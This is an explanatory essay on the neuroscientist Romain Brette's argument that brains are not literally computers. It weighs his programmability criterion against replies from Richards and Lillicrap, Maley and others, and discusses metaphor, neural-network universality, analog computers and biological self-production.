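# Romain Brette on whether brains are computers

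## The 2022 paper and how neuroscience uses computer terms

Scientists have compared brains with computers since the 1940s. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modeled nerve cells as on-off units and showed that networks of these units can carry out any logical function. Today a neuroscientist can write that a brain area "computes" something or "implements an algorithm" without expecting to be asked what the words mean. Whether such sentences are literally true is still in dispute. In *Why the brain is not a computer* (November 2026), Cooperrider interviewed the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta about where the comparison might mislead researchers.

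Romain Brette is a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris and a research director at INSERM, the French institute for medical research. Brette's *Academic biography* lists work on how neurons start electrical impulses, how listeners locate sounds and, more recently, *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that controls its swimming with the same kind of impulse.

*Brains as Computers: Metaphor, Analogy, Theory or Fact?* is a mini review of less than four pages that Brette published in *Frontiers in Ecology and Evolution* on 29 April 2022. It is one of twelve articles in the collection *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (2023), edited by Giorgio Matassi, Pedro Martinez and Bud Mishra.

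Brette takes a computer to be something that can be programmed. Nobody programs a brain, unless an immaterial mind does, as a few dualists have believed. He concludes that brains are not literally computers, and that neuroscientists who speak of computation and algorithms in the brain are mostly using metaphors without acknowledging it. He grants that metaphors can be useful, but objects that writers who rely on these ones skip the questions that a theory of cognition would have to answer, such as what the steps of the supposed algorithm are.

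### The terms

A *program* is a set of explicit instructions, fixed in advance, that fully specify what a system will do. A *computer*, in Brette's sense, is anything programmable, whatever it is made of. Analog and quantum computers count, though they execute programs in different ways. The instructions can be steps, as in the language C, or logical propositions, as in Prolog.

An *algorithm* is a finite procedure that turns an input into an output by elementary operations in a set order. In long multiplication, for example, the input is a pair of whole numbers, the elementary operations are single-digit products, additions and carries, and anyone who applies them in the right order gets the product. Programs in C and in Prolog could both carry out this algorithm, so it is not tied to either language.

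A *function*, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. It is a *computable function* if some algorithm can produce the right output for every input. Multiplication is computable, but the function that pairs every program with whether it will ever stop is not, because no algorithm gets every case right. Calling a relation between two quantities computable therefore means only that some algorithm could reproduce it, and does not describe the process that actually connects them.

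### Metaphor or analogy

Neuroscientists throughout the field use the computer terms that Brette objects to. They say that the brain computes the location of a sound from the waves that reach the ears. They look for the algorithms of decision-making and ask how the brain implements them. They speak of hardware, software and neural codes, and of "reading" the brain when they measure its activity and "writing" to it when they stimulate it. Brette himself began modeling how listeners locate sounds around 2008, and in the same period he helped write Brian, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons. So he does not object to using computers to model brains. On his home page, he makes the broader complaint that theories of the brain take most of their concepts from computer science and engineering and largely ignore theoretical biology.

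The paper's subtitle lists four ways to interpret the claim that the brain is a computer. It would be a fact if researchers had found programs in the brain and a way to change them arbitrarily, and Brette holds that they have not. It would be a theory if someone seriously proposed it as literally true. Wilder Penfield, who mapped which regions of the cortex correspond to which parts of the body, did so in 1975. He was a dualist who thought that the mind programs the brain, a view few neuroscientists would accept now.

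The other two options are comparisons. In an *analogy*, the writer explicitly says that the brain is like a computer, and perhaps in what respects. In a *metaphor*, the writer makes the comparison implicitly, by using one domain's words for another. Brette classes most of the usage as metaphor because neuroscientists seldom state the comparison. "The brain is like a computer in this respect" may lead readers to ask about other respects, whereas "This circuit computes the direction of the sound" has no "like" and reads as a finding.

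He supports this with examples rather than a count of papers, so "most" rests on his knowledge of the field. Some of his colleagues would also deny that they are comparing anything. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, observed that the literal reading had become quite popular. They described it as the view that brains, laptops and smartphones all satisfy one abstract mathematical definition.

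A comparison can shape how people reason even when it is unstated. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in their 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By* that people think with metaphors they do not notice. Brette quotes a passage on how a metaphor can "provide part of the inferential structure that we reason with". For example, someone who describes remembering as the retrieval of stored information will naturally ask where the store is, how much it holds and in what format, while someone who describes it as something a person does might first ask what prompted it. Researchers who use the first description could spend years looking for the storage format without anyone having argued that there is one.

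### Metaphors as morphisms

From 2013 Brette set aside a day a week to think about the concepts of his field, and he wrote up the results on a blog. In one post Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, explains what makes a metaphor worth having, with a notion from mathematics. A *morphism* is a map from one domain to another that preserves structure. In algebra, let f map a set X, with an operation ∗, to a set Y, with an operation ×. Then f is a morphism if, for any a and b in X,

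f(a ∗ b) = f(a) × f(b)

Some maps give the same answer whether one combines two things and then maps the result, or maps them first and then combines them. Logarithms are a familiar example. Because log(ab) = log a + log b, a table of logarithms lets people replace multiplication with addition. A list that gave each number an arbitrary label would also be a map, but nobody could use it to calculate.

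On this account, metaphors work in a similar way. The phrase "cast light on an issue" maps light to words, the visible object to the issue, and seeing to understanding. The phrase works because a relation carries over too. Words about an issue let people understand it, just as light on an object lets people see it.

Brette's scientific example is the comparison of the heart to a pump. The pump's chamber corresponds to a ventricle, its liquid to blood, and its inlet and outlet valves to the valves that let blood into the ventricle and out to the artery. Matching the parts only labels them, and the explanation comes from how they relate to each other. When a pump's chamber or a ventricle contracts, the pressure inside rises, the inlet valve shuts, the outlet valve opens and the liquid leaves in one direction. Anyone who understands the pump can therefore work out things about the heart that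 they have never observed. For example, a pump with a leaky inlet valve pushes some of its liquid backward at every stroke, so a heart with a leaky valve should do the same, and it does. If it didn't, the comparison would have failed at that point, and physiologists would have had to narrow it or give it up.

A metaphor in this sense is itself a theory, with a structure taken from another domain, so the four options in the paper's subtitle overlap more than they seem to, and calling something a metaphor is not an insult. In *The brain-computer analogy*, a review of the whole collection, Matassi and Martinez (2023) instead hold that metaphors supply a vivid image but have no explanatory power, while analogies explain because they transfer knowledge of how something functions. They class the brain-computer comparison as an analogy. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since they too quote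 an account of analogy as a mapping that preserves relations.

They cite the "code" that molecular genetics took from information theory as an example of an analogy that explains, whereas Brette lists "the genome is a code for the organism" among the metaphors that biologists no longer notice. Both can be right, because "code" describes a real structure in the fixed table that pairs triplets of DNA letters with amino acids, but no such table pairs genes with the parts of an organism.

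Brette then responds to colleagues who insist that "the brain implements algorithms" is literally true. Some say they mean an abstract property, not a program in C++. He answers that metaphors are always about abstract properties, and that people who talk about casting light on an issue have no particular lamp in mind. Others widen the definition of "algorithm" to cover whatever happens between sensory signals (the "input") and motor commands (the "output"). Every brain must satisfy this definition, so the claim becomes trivially true and explains nothing. Even a kettle would run an algorithm in this sense, between the flip of its switch and the boiling of the water. The textbook definition makes the claim informative, but the claim may then be wrong. For this reason, Brette has little patience with the reply, made by Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap in the same collection, that the debate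 is a matter of semantics.

The dilemma is a good argument against definitions that have lost all their structure, but Brette goes too far when he suggests that the claim can be insightful only as long as it is metaphorical. His own example of the heart is a counterexample. If a pump is anything that moves a fluid by mechanical action, the heart is literally a pump, and a medical student still learns something from classifying it that way. A defender of the literal claim about brains can hope for a similar definition of "computer", one abstract enough to cover brains and laptops but rich enough to support inferences about both. Even such a definition would carry a risk. Baria and Cross point out that a gun is literally a hole-puncher if a hole-puncher is anything that puts holes in things, but that it would be unwise to advertise guns that way.

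### The double metaphor

Computer terms seem to suit the mind remarkably well, and Brette thinks this is because they were taken from the mind in the first place. In the seventeenth century a computer was a person who calculated. Grier's *When Computers Were Human* tells the history of these workers, who did scientific calculations by hand, beginning with his own grandmother. In the eighteenth century Alexis Clairaut split the work of predicting the return of Halley's Comet with two colleagues, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute. In the nineteenth the Royal Observatory at Greenwich hired boys, some only fifteen, and gave them printed forms to fill in by standard methods. When the University of Pennsylvania built the electronic computer ENIAC during the Second World War, the six people who set up its problems came from a corps of human computers.

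The designers of the machines had human computers in mind. In a 1950 description that Matassi and Martinez quote, Alan Turing explicitly compares the digital computer to a human one, part by part. The machine has a store that corresponds to the human computer's paper and book of rules, a unit that does the calculating, and a control that ensures the instructions are used correctly.

Other words came from psychology and anatomy. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a design for another electronic computer, von Neumann (1945) gave the machine "organs" for arithmetic and control. He wrote that it needed a considerable "memory", because the partial results of a multiplication "must be remembered". Turing used the plainer word "store", so "memory" was a choice. Von Neumann also called the input and output parts afferent and efferent, the anatomical terms for nerves that lead into and out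 of the brain. Journalists went further. Baria and Cross list titles from the 1940s such as "Electrical Memory" and "It Thinks With Electrons".

In neuroscience, "memory" is a *double metaphor*, because engineers borrowed the word from people to describe machines, and neuroscientists then borrowed it from machines to describe brains. Brette writes that it is people who remember; a computer that opens a text file does not literally remember what anyone typed. When a neuroscientist says that a circuit stores a memory, the claim seems to connect physiology to psychology only because the word "memory" already has a psychological meaning.

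Brette quotes a remark by Harry Smit and Peter Hacker that to take the brain for a computer is "doubly mistaken". In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker define this fallacy as ascribing to a part of an animal what applies only to the whole animal. Baria and Cross add that people now describe computers in human terms as well as people in computer terms, as when they say that a laptop sleeps or that a tired person lacks bandwidth. Hutto, Myin and colleagues, whose *The Cognitive Basis of Computation* Brette cites on the history, would keep to the original meaning of computing, which they take to be something that people do with symbols and with devices they build for the purpose. Even when someone does a sum in their head, they hold, it is the person who computes, not the brain.

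This history explains the metaphor's appeal but gives no reason to think the metaphor false, because a word's origin does not limit what it can later accurately describe. Physicists took "force" and "work" from human effort, defined them, and now apply them literally to planets and gases. "Memory" could likewise be defined as a lasting change of state that affects later operations. By that definition, both a magnetic tape and a synapse have memory.

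The history lets Brette state the claim at issue more precisely. Human computers followed explicit rules, one step at a time. On his reading, to say that all cognition is computation is to say that a cat judging a jump unconsciously does the sort of thing human computers did on paper, which might be true but is far from obvious.

The clerks also pose a difficulty for Brette. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person who does long multiplication is literally a computer, in a trivial sense. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, he withdraws this, saying that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer because neither is programmable. The earlier position fits the history better. A boy at Greenwich with a printed form was following explicit instructions that somebody else had written, and a different form would have given him a different calculation. But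 the form specified only his arithmetic, not the rest of his behavior, which may be what Brette has in mind in the later work.

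## Whether a computer must be programmable

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both study learning in brains and artificial networks, published their case less than three months before Brette's paper. They think the two sides use the word "computer" differently and that each is right about its own usage.

Richards and Lillicrap write that academics outside computer science usually take "computer" to mean a human-made machine that processes its inputs one step at a time. Brains, by contrast, do a huge number of things in parallel, and they control a body whose movements keep changing what the senses take in. Richards and Lillicrap fully agree with the critics that the computer, in this sense, is a poor metaphor for the brain.

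Computer scientists mean something more abstract by "computer". Formally, a computer is physical machinery that implements an algorithm for a computable function, but almost anything fits that description. A thrown ball follows a parabola, which is a computable function, and someone who wanted points on the curve could throw the ball and track it. Computer scientists don't call balls computers, but they do speak literally of DNA, quantum and analog computers. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that in practice the word refers to machinery that could, in theory, compute *any* computable function. "In theory" sets aside limits of time, memory, energy and noise. Without that qualification, even a laptop would be excluded, because it couldn't count the primes below a large enough number. The ball doesn't qualify because it can compute only the functions that describe its own motion.

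They have two main arguments that brains meet this standard. The first is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program a laptop can, given enough time. The second is that real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial neural networks can, which according to known theorems includes computing any computable function. They do not infer that brains are computers from the fact that computers can simulate them, since a computer can also simulate a bouncing ball.

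A defender of the literal claim needs this kind of definition. It covers brains and laptops but leaves out balls and kettles. It would also let neuroscientists apply the theory of computation to brains and ask what kind of computer a brain is.

### The pile of components

Brette replies that the definition is vague about what "can" means. Given an infinite pile of electronic components, someone could build a circuit to compute any computable function. So the pile "can in theory" compute any computable function, as can any large enough group of atoms, but neither is a computer. To turn the pile into a computer, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit when a user gives it instructions. When people say that a laptop can compute a function, they mean that it will do so if given the right instructions. On Brette's reading, then, the definition already requires a programmable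 machine, but leaves this requirement implicit.

He makes the same objection to the argument from neural networks. The model neuron of McCulloch and Pitts adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ, the rule is

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

If both weights are 1, the unit behaves as follows.

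| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Output at threshold 2 | Output at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 2, the unit computes AND, firing only if both inputs are on. Lowering the threshold to 1 or raising both weights to 2 makes it compute OR, firing if at least one input is on. A modeler can build any logical function by combining units like these, with some negative weights. But the unit with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 computes only AND. It can compute OR only in the sense that the modeler can change its threshold or weights.

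But adding a third input, c, to the example weakens the objection. This input also has weight 1, and the threshold stays at 2. When c is off, the unit needs both of the other inputs to reach the threshold, so it computes AND. When c is on, it needs only one of them, so it computes OR. Since c selects the function without any change to the weights or threshold, it acts as a one-bit program.

In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved that a single network with fixed weights can compute every computable function, taking the program as data. Their network has fewer than 100,000 units and simulates a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads a description of any other such machine and then does what that machine would do. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) reduced the number of units to about 1,000.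 In the excerpt from his 2026 book, Brette says that the universality of McCulloch and Pitts's networks depends on someone being free to reset the parameters. He is right about their theorem, but Siegelmann and Sontag's networks are universal without any change to their parameters.

A network of this kind is a computer by both Brette's definition and Richards and Lillicrap's. The definitions agree here because a machine that nobody rebuilds can compute every computable function only if something specifies which one to compute, and that specification is a program. So if "can" excludes rebuilding, universality and programmability are nearly equivalent. The two sides then disagree less about the word "computer" than about whether a brain is more like the 1,000-unit network or the pile.

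The theorems can't settle that, because they show only that some arrangement of idealized neurons is universal, not that a cat's brain, or any other, has such an arrangement. A fixed number of these idealized neurons can hold unlimited data only if the activity of some of them carries an unlimited number of digits, and even slight noise would wipe out the later digits. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, extended the result to a smoother and more widely used response curve, but they too assumed a model without noise. Richards and Lillicrap set noise aside for every kind of computer, but doing so is a bigger idealization for these networks than for a laptop, whose circuits keep restoring each voltage to a clean 0 or 1.

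The argument from pencil and paper is better. A person who can read and follow rules can do a new calculation when given new instructions, without being rewired, and the paper supplies the extra memory. This answers the objection about the pile of components, but only for people who have learned to follow instructions, not for infants or any other animal.

### Parameters and variables

In the excerpt, Brette also argues that synaptic weights are a different kind of quantity in the brain than in a model. In a model, the weights are *parameters*, which the modeler sets and which stay fixed while the model runs. The activity of the units is a *dynamical variable*, which changes by the model's own laws. 王 (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), explains the difference with a desk lamp. A person sets the brightness knob, whereas the bulb heats up by itself once the current is on.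 Brette argues that the brain has nothing like the knob, because synapses strengthen and weaken through the brain's own processes, so their weights are dynamical variables like everything else. He thinks the modeler's division between parameters and variables is really one between a user, who makes arbitrary changes, and a computer, which makes lawful ones.

Ordinary computers are a problem for this argument. Nearly all of them store programs in the same memory as data, so a program is itself a changeable state of the machine. When a phone installs an update, instructions already in the phone write new instructions over old ones. Each change follows from the phone's previous state and the incoming signal, as lawfully as any change at a synapse. A physical description of the phone would therefore have to include its program among the dynamical variables, yet the phone is programmable. So the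 fact that synaptic weights are dynamical variables is not enough to show that brains are not programmable.

What the phone has, and the brain seems to lack, is a route by which someone can put those states into whatever pattern they choose. Brette asks for just this when he says concretely what programmability is: a way for a user to give a system instructions so that it behaves in a certain way. Nobody has such a route to the synapses. A piano teacher certainly changes a pupil's synapses, but has no idea which ones, and could not set them one by one if they did. This seems to me<br>

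 the better argument, and it holds whether or not weights count as variables.

### Who would do the programming

If a brain is a programmed computer, someone or something must program it. Penfield's answer was the mind, which fits the definition better than any other candidate because it is an agent outside the brain that decides what the brain is to do. But this answer requires an immaterial mind that somehow acts on neurons. It also moves deciding and understanding out of the brain, so calling the brain a computer no longer helps to explain them.

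Brette has two objections to the claim that evolution programs the brain, which a biologist might prefer to make, at least about instincts. First, the genome contains no map of the brain, not even a coarse one of brain areas. Genes specify proteins and constrain development, and a mutation is more likely to produce a bigger brain or a different pattern of folds than to add a connection between two particular neurons. Second, programming means laying out instructions to reach a goal. Evolution has no goals, so taken literally, the claim describes intelligent design rather than Darwinism. In *The brain, in theory*, his website's summary of the book, Brette likewise argues that evolution is not engineering, because engineering needs a purpose and a plan.

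The second objection shows that evolution is not a programmer, but its products could still contain programs. A computer would run a working C program even if a monkey had typed it by chance. Brette's 2022 definition of a program does not mention a goal. The first objection is stronger. If the genome does not specify the brain's wiring, it can hardly specify in advance what the wiring will do, so the defender cannot identify a set of instructions that would be the program.

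Some connectionists, who explain cognition by networks of simple units, might say that the brain's synaptic weights are the program and that learning rewrites it. Brette answers that learning follows particular rules, so the changes are not arbitrary, and that a cat cannot program itself to play chess. Someone able to rewire the cat's brain might get it to play chess, but that person would be doing the programming, as with the pile of components.

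The argument about rules would also show that a phone isn't programmable, since a phone follows rules when it rewrites its memory. The cat example is more convincing because it shows how narrow the range of possible changes is. A phone can run a chess program as easily as a calendar, but no experience could teach a cat chess. People are a harder case because they can give themselves instructions in advance. Someone can work out a procedure on Monday, write it down, and follow it on Friday without remembering the reasons for it, and they could have written a different procedure.

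Other people can also do the programming. Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* introduces "unorganized" machines and suggests that an infant's cortex is one. Turing, quoted by the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, described one type as about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons. He proposed to educate such machines by reward and punishment, and in one case continued until the machine was organized much like the ACE, an electronic computer he had designed.

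Turing's proposal fits Brette's argument. Before its education, an unorganized machine is much like the pile of components, because it could become a computer but is not one yet. Education turns it into a computer, and only then can someone program it by giving it instructions. On this view, an infant is not a computer, but an adult who has been to school may be.

### Whether a person can be a computer

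In 2022 Brette accepted something close to this, since the concession that he later withdrew covered educated people but not young children.

The withdrawal was a mistake by Brette's own concrete test, because giving a Greenwich clerk a new form was enough to get a new calculation. If his reason is that the form did not *fully* specify what the clerk did, the same is true of a program, which does not specify when a laptop's fan comes on. But the program does specify what the laptop computes, just as the form specified what the clerk computed.

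A better argument for Brette would be that clerks can refuse. They follow the form because they understand it and have agreed to do the work, whereas a laptop runs its program without having to agree. This difference matters a good deal if autonomy is essential to organisms, but it concerns why the instructions take effect, not whether they do. As long as the clerk is willing, a different form produces a different result.

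The 2022 concession therefore looks right, and Brette would have lost little by keeping it. It implies that some people are computers some of the time, but not that a cat is one, or that the clerk is running a program when they catch a ball on the way home. Richards and Lillicrap also move rather quickly from what a person can do to what a brain is. The person needs eyes, a hand and a supply of paper to follow a long program, and Smit and Hacker would say that the person follows it, not the brain. Even if one rejects that objection, the clerk's ability to follow any program reveals very little about how neurons make this possible.

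### Slide rules and analog computers

Brette requires a computer to have programs, and Richards and Lillicrap require it to be universal. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), the philosopher Maley rejects both requirements because analog computation needs neither. Maley suggests that both sides may have mistaken a feature of digital computers for a feature of all computation.

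A slide rule is a simple example of a device that people can compute with but can't program. It has two rulers that slide against each other, each with its numbers spaced by their logarithms. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lines up the 1 on the first ruler with the 2 on the second, then reads the number opposite the 3 on the first ruler. That number is 6, because the two lengths add up and log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Engineers computed with slide rules for generations, even though a slide rule holds no instructions and can't be made to sort a list of names.

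Other analog devices are programmable. An electronic analog computer of the mid-twentieth century had a panel of sockets connected to components that added voltages, multiplied them by a constant, or accumulated them over time. Suppose an engineer wanted to know how a cup of coffee cools. If x is the difference in temperature between the coffee and the room, then roughly

dx/dt = −kx

where k sets how fast the coffee loses heat. The engineer took the output of an accumulating component, multiplied it by −k, and fed it back into the input. The voltage then fell along the same curve as the temperature. For a different equation, the engineer moved the cables. The cabling was the program, so this machine was a computer in Brette's sense.

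The panel of sockets also makes the case of the pile of components look less clear-cut. Connecting the panel's sockets with cables is roughly like soldering the components together. Unlike the pile, the panel has an organization that lasts from one problem to the next, and its designers meant people to rewire it, but these are differences of degree, and programmability is probably a matter of degree too.

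Maley's objection only partly applies to Brette, who said only that computers must be programmable. Brette treated the claim that the brain *computes* as separate, and perhaps less misleading. A slide rule computes without being programmable, so it is a counterexample only to the view that all computing needs a program. It is not a computer by Brette's definition or by Richards and Lillicrap's, but Maley counts as a computing device any mechanism that works on representations in the right way, including slide rules, abacuses and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears.

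The example is still useful to people who think that brains compute, because it shows that they don't need to find a programmer. A brain might compute with many fixed devices, each suited to one task, without being a computer in Brette's sense. Brette observes that debates about computationalism are generally about whether the brain computes. He cites David Marr, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, who thought it misleading to call the brain a computer "without qualification" and preferred to call it an information-processing device. That debate continues. In The Transmitter's panel discussion *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?*, released on 2 December 2026, the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela discussed whether researchers should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

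## Biological organization and autonomy

Brette also argues from the fact that a brain is living tissue that keeps rebuilding itself. He gave this argument only a few lines in 2022, most of them in a paragraph on hardware and software. In his 2026 book, he develops it at length and bases a different picture of the brain on it.

### Hardware and software

Brette argues that there can be no program without a division between *hardware*, the fixed part of a computer that carries out instructions, and *software*, the changeable part that contains them. The bits that make one model of processor add two numbers may make another model do something else. If the hardware kept changing too, the instructions would no longer specify what the machine will do, so they wouldn't be a program.

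Synaptic weights can't be the brain's whole program, because they don't fully specify what a neuron does. In the model neuron described earlier, lowering the threshold turned AND into OR without changing the weights. Real neurons also adjust their thresholds, a process called intrinsic plasticity. One could count the threshold as part of the program, but neurons also grow branches, gain and lose synapses, and replace the proteins in their membranes. If all of this belongs to the program, no fixed part of the neuron is left to execute it.

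Brette takes the argument from *Levels and loops*, a 1999 paper by the brain theorist Anthony Bell. Bell called the computer a dualistic entity, with a "physical set-up designed not to interfere with its logical set-up", and argued that the brain is not dualistic in this way.

In Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), a podcast interview about the book, Brette explains how engineers let programmers ignore how electrons behave while a circuit settles. Voltages fluctuate, so to store a bit, engineers connect two transistors to form a flip-flop, which settles into one of two stable states. A clock ensures that flip-flops affect each other only once they have settled, so what the electrons do in the meantime doesn't change the result.

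Neurons have no such clock, and Brette says they are basically never at equilibrium. When a few ions pass through a channel in a neuron's membrane, they change the voltage tens of micrometers away, which may open other channels there. Molecular events and the state of the whole cell thus affect each other.

The contrast is one of degree. A neuron whose voltage crosses its threshold produces a full-sized impulse, and the nerve fiber regenerates this impulse along its length, so most smaller fluctuations never reach the next cell. A flip-flop does something similar. The separation in computers is also imperfect, since a stray particle from space can flip a bit in memory. But engineers treat such events as faults, whereas a neuron's changing chemistry is part of how it normally works.

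### Self-production

Brette writes that a living organism continuously produces its own structure, including its synapses, rather than simply adjusting "molecular knobs". He makes this point in one sentence in 2022 and refers readers to several theoretical biologists.

In 1974, Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make the components that carry them out, along with the boundary that holds those components together. They illustrated this with a simple simulation. A catalyst on a grid turns pairs of particles into links, and the links join into a chain that can close around the catalyst like a membrane. Links fall apart at random, but the membrane traps spare ones inside that can fill the gaps, so it can outlast any of its links.

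Something similar happens in neurons. Brette cites a half-life of about one week for proteins in the hippocampus of mice. If every protein had this half-life, the fraction of the original molecules left after t days would be

2^(−t/7)

or about 5% after a month and 0.1% after ten weeks. Yet a neuron can live for as long as the animal does, and in people that may be a hundred years. What lasts is the cell's form, because the cell makes new proteins about as fast as old ones break down. Brette calls the cell an *attractor*, a state toward which a system keeps returning.

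Brette uses this point against Randy Gallistel, who argues that the brain must store memories in some very stable molecule because proteins don't last. He answers that an organization can be stable even when its material is not. But he grants that cells contain some stable structures, such as nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. A neuron keeps most of its DNA for life, so it is an exaggeration to say, as Brette does in summarizing Bell, that everything in a brain is "soft".

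### Closure of constraints

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, whom Brette also cites, gave a more exact account of self-production in 2015. Their basic notion is the *constraint*, a structure that channels a process without changing while the process lasts. Brette's example is an enzyme, which makes a chemical reaction possible but is neither an ingredient nor a product, and supplies no energy. A pipe similarly constrains the flow of water.

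In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one other constraint and helps to maintain at least one other. Montévil and Mossio call this *closure of constraints*.

In a bacterium, for example, an enzyme helps turn small molecules into lipids, the fatty molecules that make up membranes. The enzyme comes out of each reaction unchanged, so it is a constraint on that reaction. The lipids then join the cell's membrane, which is also a constraint because it holds the cell's contents together and isn't used up in doing so. When the enzyme eventually breaks down, the cell builds a replacement from ingredients that the membrane has kept inside. The enzyme and the membrane therefore help maintain each other, though the bacterium still has to take in food from outside.

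A laptop also has constraints, such as its processor, which channels electric current. But the current does not repair the processor, and when the processor fails, someone has to replace it with one made in a factory.

Brette thinks the genome is one more constraint on this activity, not the fixed program behind it. Some of his best evidence comes from research on *Paramecium* from the 1950s and 1960s. Two of these cells sometimes fail to separate after mating and fuse into a double cell with two mouths. When the double cell divides, its offspring are also double, although they have the same genome as single cells. Experimenters also turned around some of the cilia, the tiny hairs with which the cell swims. The reversed pattern spread along the row and persisted through later generations, because new cilia grow between old ones and line up with them. The genome limits which proteins the cell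 can make, but the cell's existing structure helps determine how they are arranged.

### Whether self-production rules out computing

A brain is therefore very different from any manufactured computer. This rules out computing only if computing requires fixed hardware, and even then the hardware only has to stay fixed for as long as the computation takes. Recognizing a face takes well under a second, and few of a neuron's proteins are replaced in that time. By definition, a constraint does not change during the process it channels. So although closure of constraints is supposed to show that organisms have no hardware, a defender of the literal claim could use it to argue that constraints serve as hardware over short periods. It does not provide software, in the sense of a part that someone can set to whatever they like.

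Some computing may not need separate software; a slide rule, for example, has none. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, described what he called "mortal computation", in which a network learns to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware. What it has learned is of little use on any other device and is lost when the hardware fails. Such a device would have no program that anyone could copy and run elsewhere, but it would be odd to deny that it computes.

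The heart is also a problem for arguing directly from biology that the brain isn't a computer. It grew without a designer, and its cells keep replacing their proteins, yet it is literally a pump. Brette therefore needs a reason why living tissue can literally pump but can't literally compute. The reason he gave in 2022 is again the argument about programmability. Self-production helps explain why researchers don't find anything like a program in the brain, but I don't think it by itself refutes the claim that the brain is literally a computer.

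Maley replies more modestly that some of what neurons do is computation, though he accepts that much of it is not. A neuron can use most of its energy to stay alive and still compute part of the time.

Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin dispute the idea of a machine behind the contrast. In *Brains beyond computers*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Brette describes a machine as an artifact that someone makes for a purpose, using knowledge and planning. In their 2021 paper, *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, Bongard and Levin agree that organisms are unlike the machines of the last century, but argue that the concept of a machine should be updated because newer machines lack many of the features that critics object to. Matassi and colleagues, who included the paper in their collection, call its view "certainly optimistic".

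Bongard and Levin have a good example in xenobots, which they and their colleagues made from frog cells. A computer program searched for shapes that would move in a chosen way, and the researchers then built some of them out of living tissue. A xenobot is a machine by Brette's definition, since people planned it for a purpose, but its cells produce themselves like any others, so something can be both a machine and a living thing. Brains are still not machines in his sense, because nobody planned them. The example also doesn't affect Brette's 2022 argument, where he set aside the word "machine" and spoke of programmable *things*. And if the concept of a machine is updated so far that it covers every organism, calling the brain a machine will be uninformative.

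### Autonomy

Brette's question of who would program a brain points to another difference between organisms and computers. People use laptops for their own purposes, such as writing a letter or doing a sum, but an organism has no outside user and acts for itself. Theoretical biologists call this *autonomy*.

In the interview with Brain Inspired, Brette connects autonomy to self-production. A living thing needs to take in energy to maintain its organization. This need gives it goals of its own, such as finding food, whereas a machine has whatever goal its programmer sets. He thinks much goal-directed behavior, though maybe not all of it, comes from this need. That qualification is sensible, since the account works well for a hungry cat but is much harder to apply to a person who skips lunch to finish a crossword.

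The argument has a gap, though, because autonomy belongs to whole organisms and the literal claim is about brains. A brain can't feed itself. It depends on the heart and lungs and, like them, works for the organism. The organism could therefore be called the brain's user, but not in the sense that programming requires, because a person who decides to stand up doesn't give their brain a list of instructions. Brette is right that brains have no programmer of this kind. But autonomy doesn't stop a whole person from following a program, as the Greenwich clerks did.

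Brette applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He thinks talk of human-level AI continues the 1950s idea that the mind is a computer, and that much of the case for human-level AI fails if that idea is wrong. He sees nothing in current AI that even remotely resembles an autonomous agent with its own goals, and he doesn't believe that adding more steps of matrix arithmetic will make a system conscious. He is skeptical that anyone could engineer a living or conscious machine, but calls himself agnostic because he has no very good argument against the possibility. These claims are mainly about life, agency and consciousness, and they don't limit which tasks an AI system can do, because a system can solve a problem without the answer mattering to it.

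### A community of living cells

In his summary of the book, Brette proposes instead seeing the brain as a "self-organized, developing community of living entities". On this view, neurons are living things rather than components. They descend from single-celled organisms that had to find food, escape predators and cope with a changing environment without a nervous system. Brette suggests that biologists first understand the cell as an autonomous living thing, and then treat cognition as the collective behavior of many such cells. He contrasts this collective behavior with a sequence of operations, which someone outside the system would have to put in order.

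"Self-organized" means that the structure comes from the way cells grow and interact, without a plan. Brette's example is the blind spot. The optic nerve has to leave the eye somewhere, and there is no room for light-sensitive cells there, so the genome doesn't need an instruction to make a blind spot.

Brette's own research on *Paramecium* illustrates what he would like neuroscientists to do. When a *Paramecium* bumps into something, the contact changes the voltage across its membrane. If the change is large enough, it sets off an electrical impulse, the cilia reverse, and the cell backs away, turns and swims off in a new direction. Researchers can follow the whole sequence from the obstacle to the escape without having to decide what the impulse stands for. Neuroscientists who record from one part of a cat's brain can rarely do this, because the part doesn't behave on its own.

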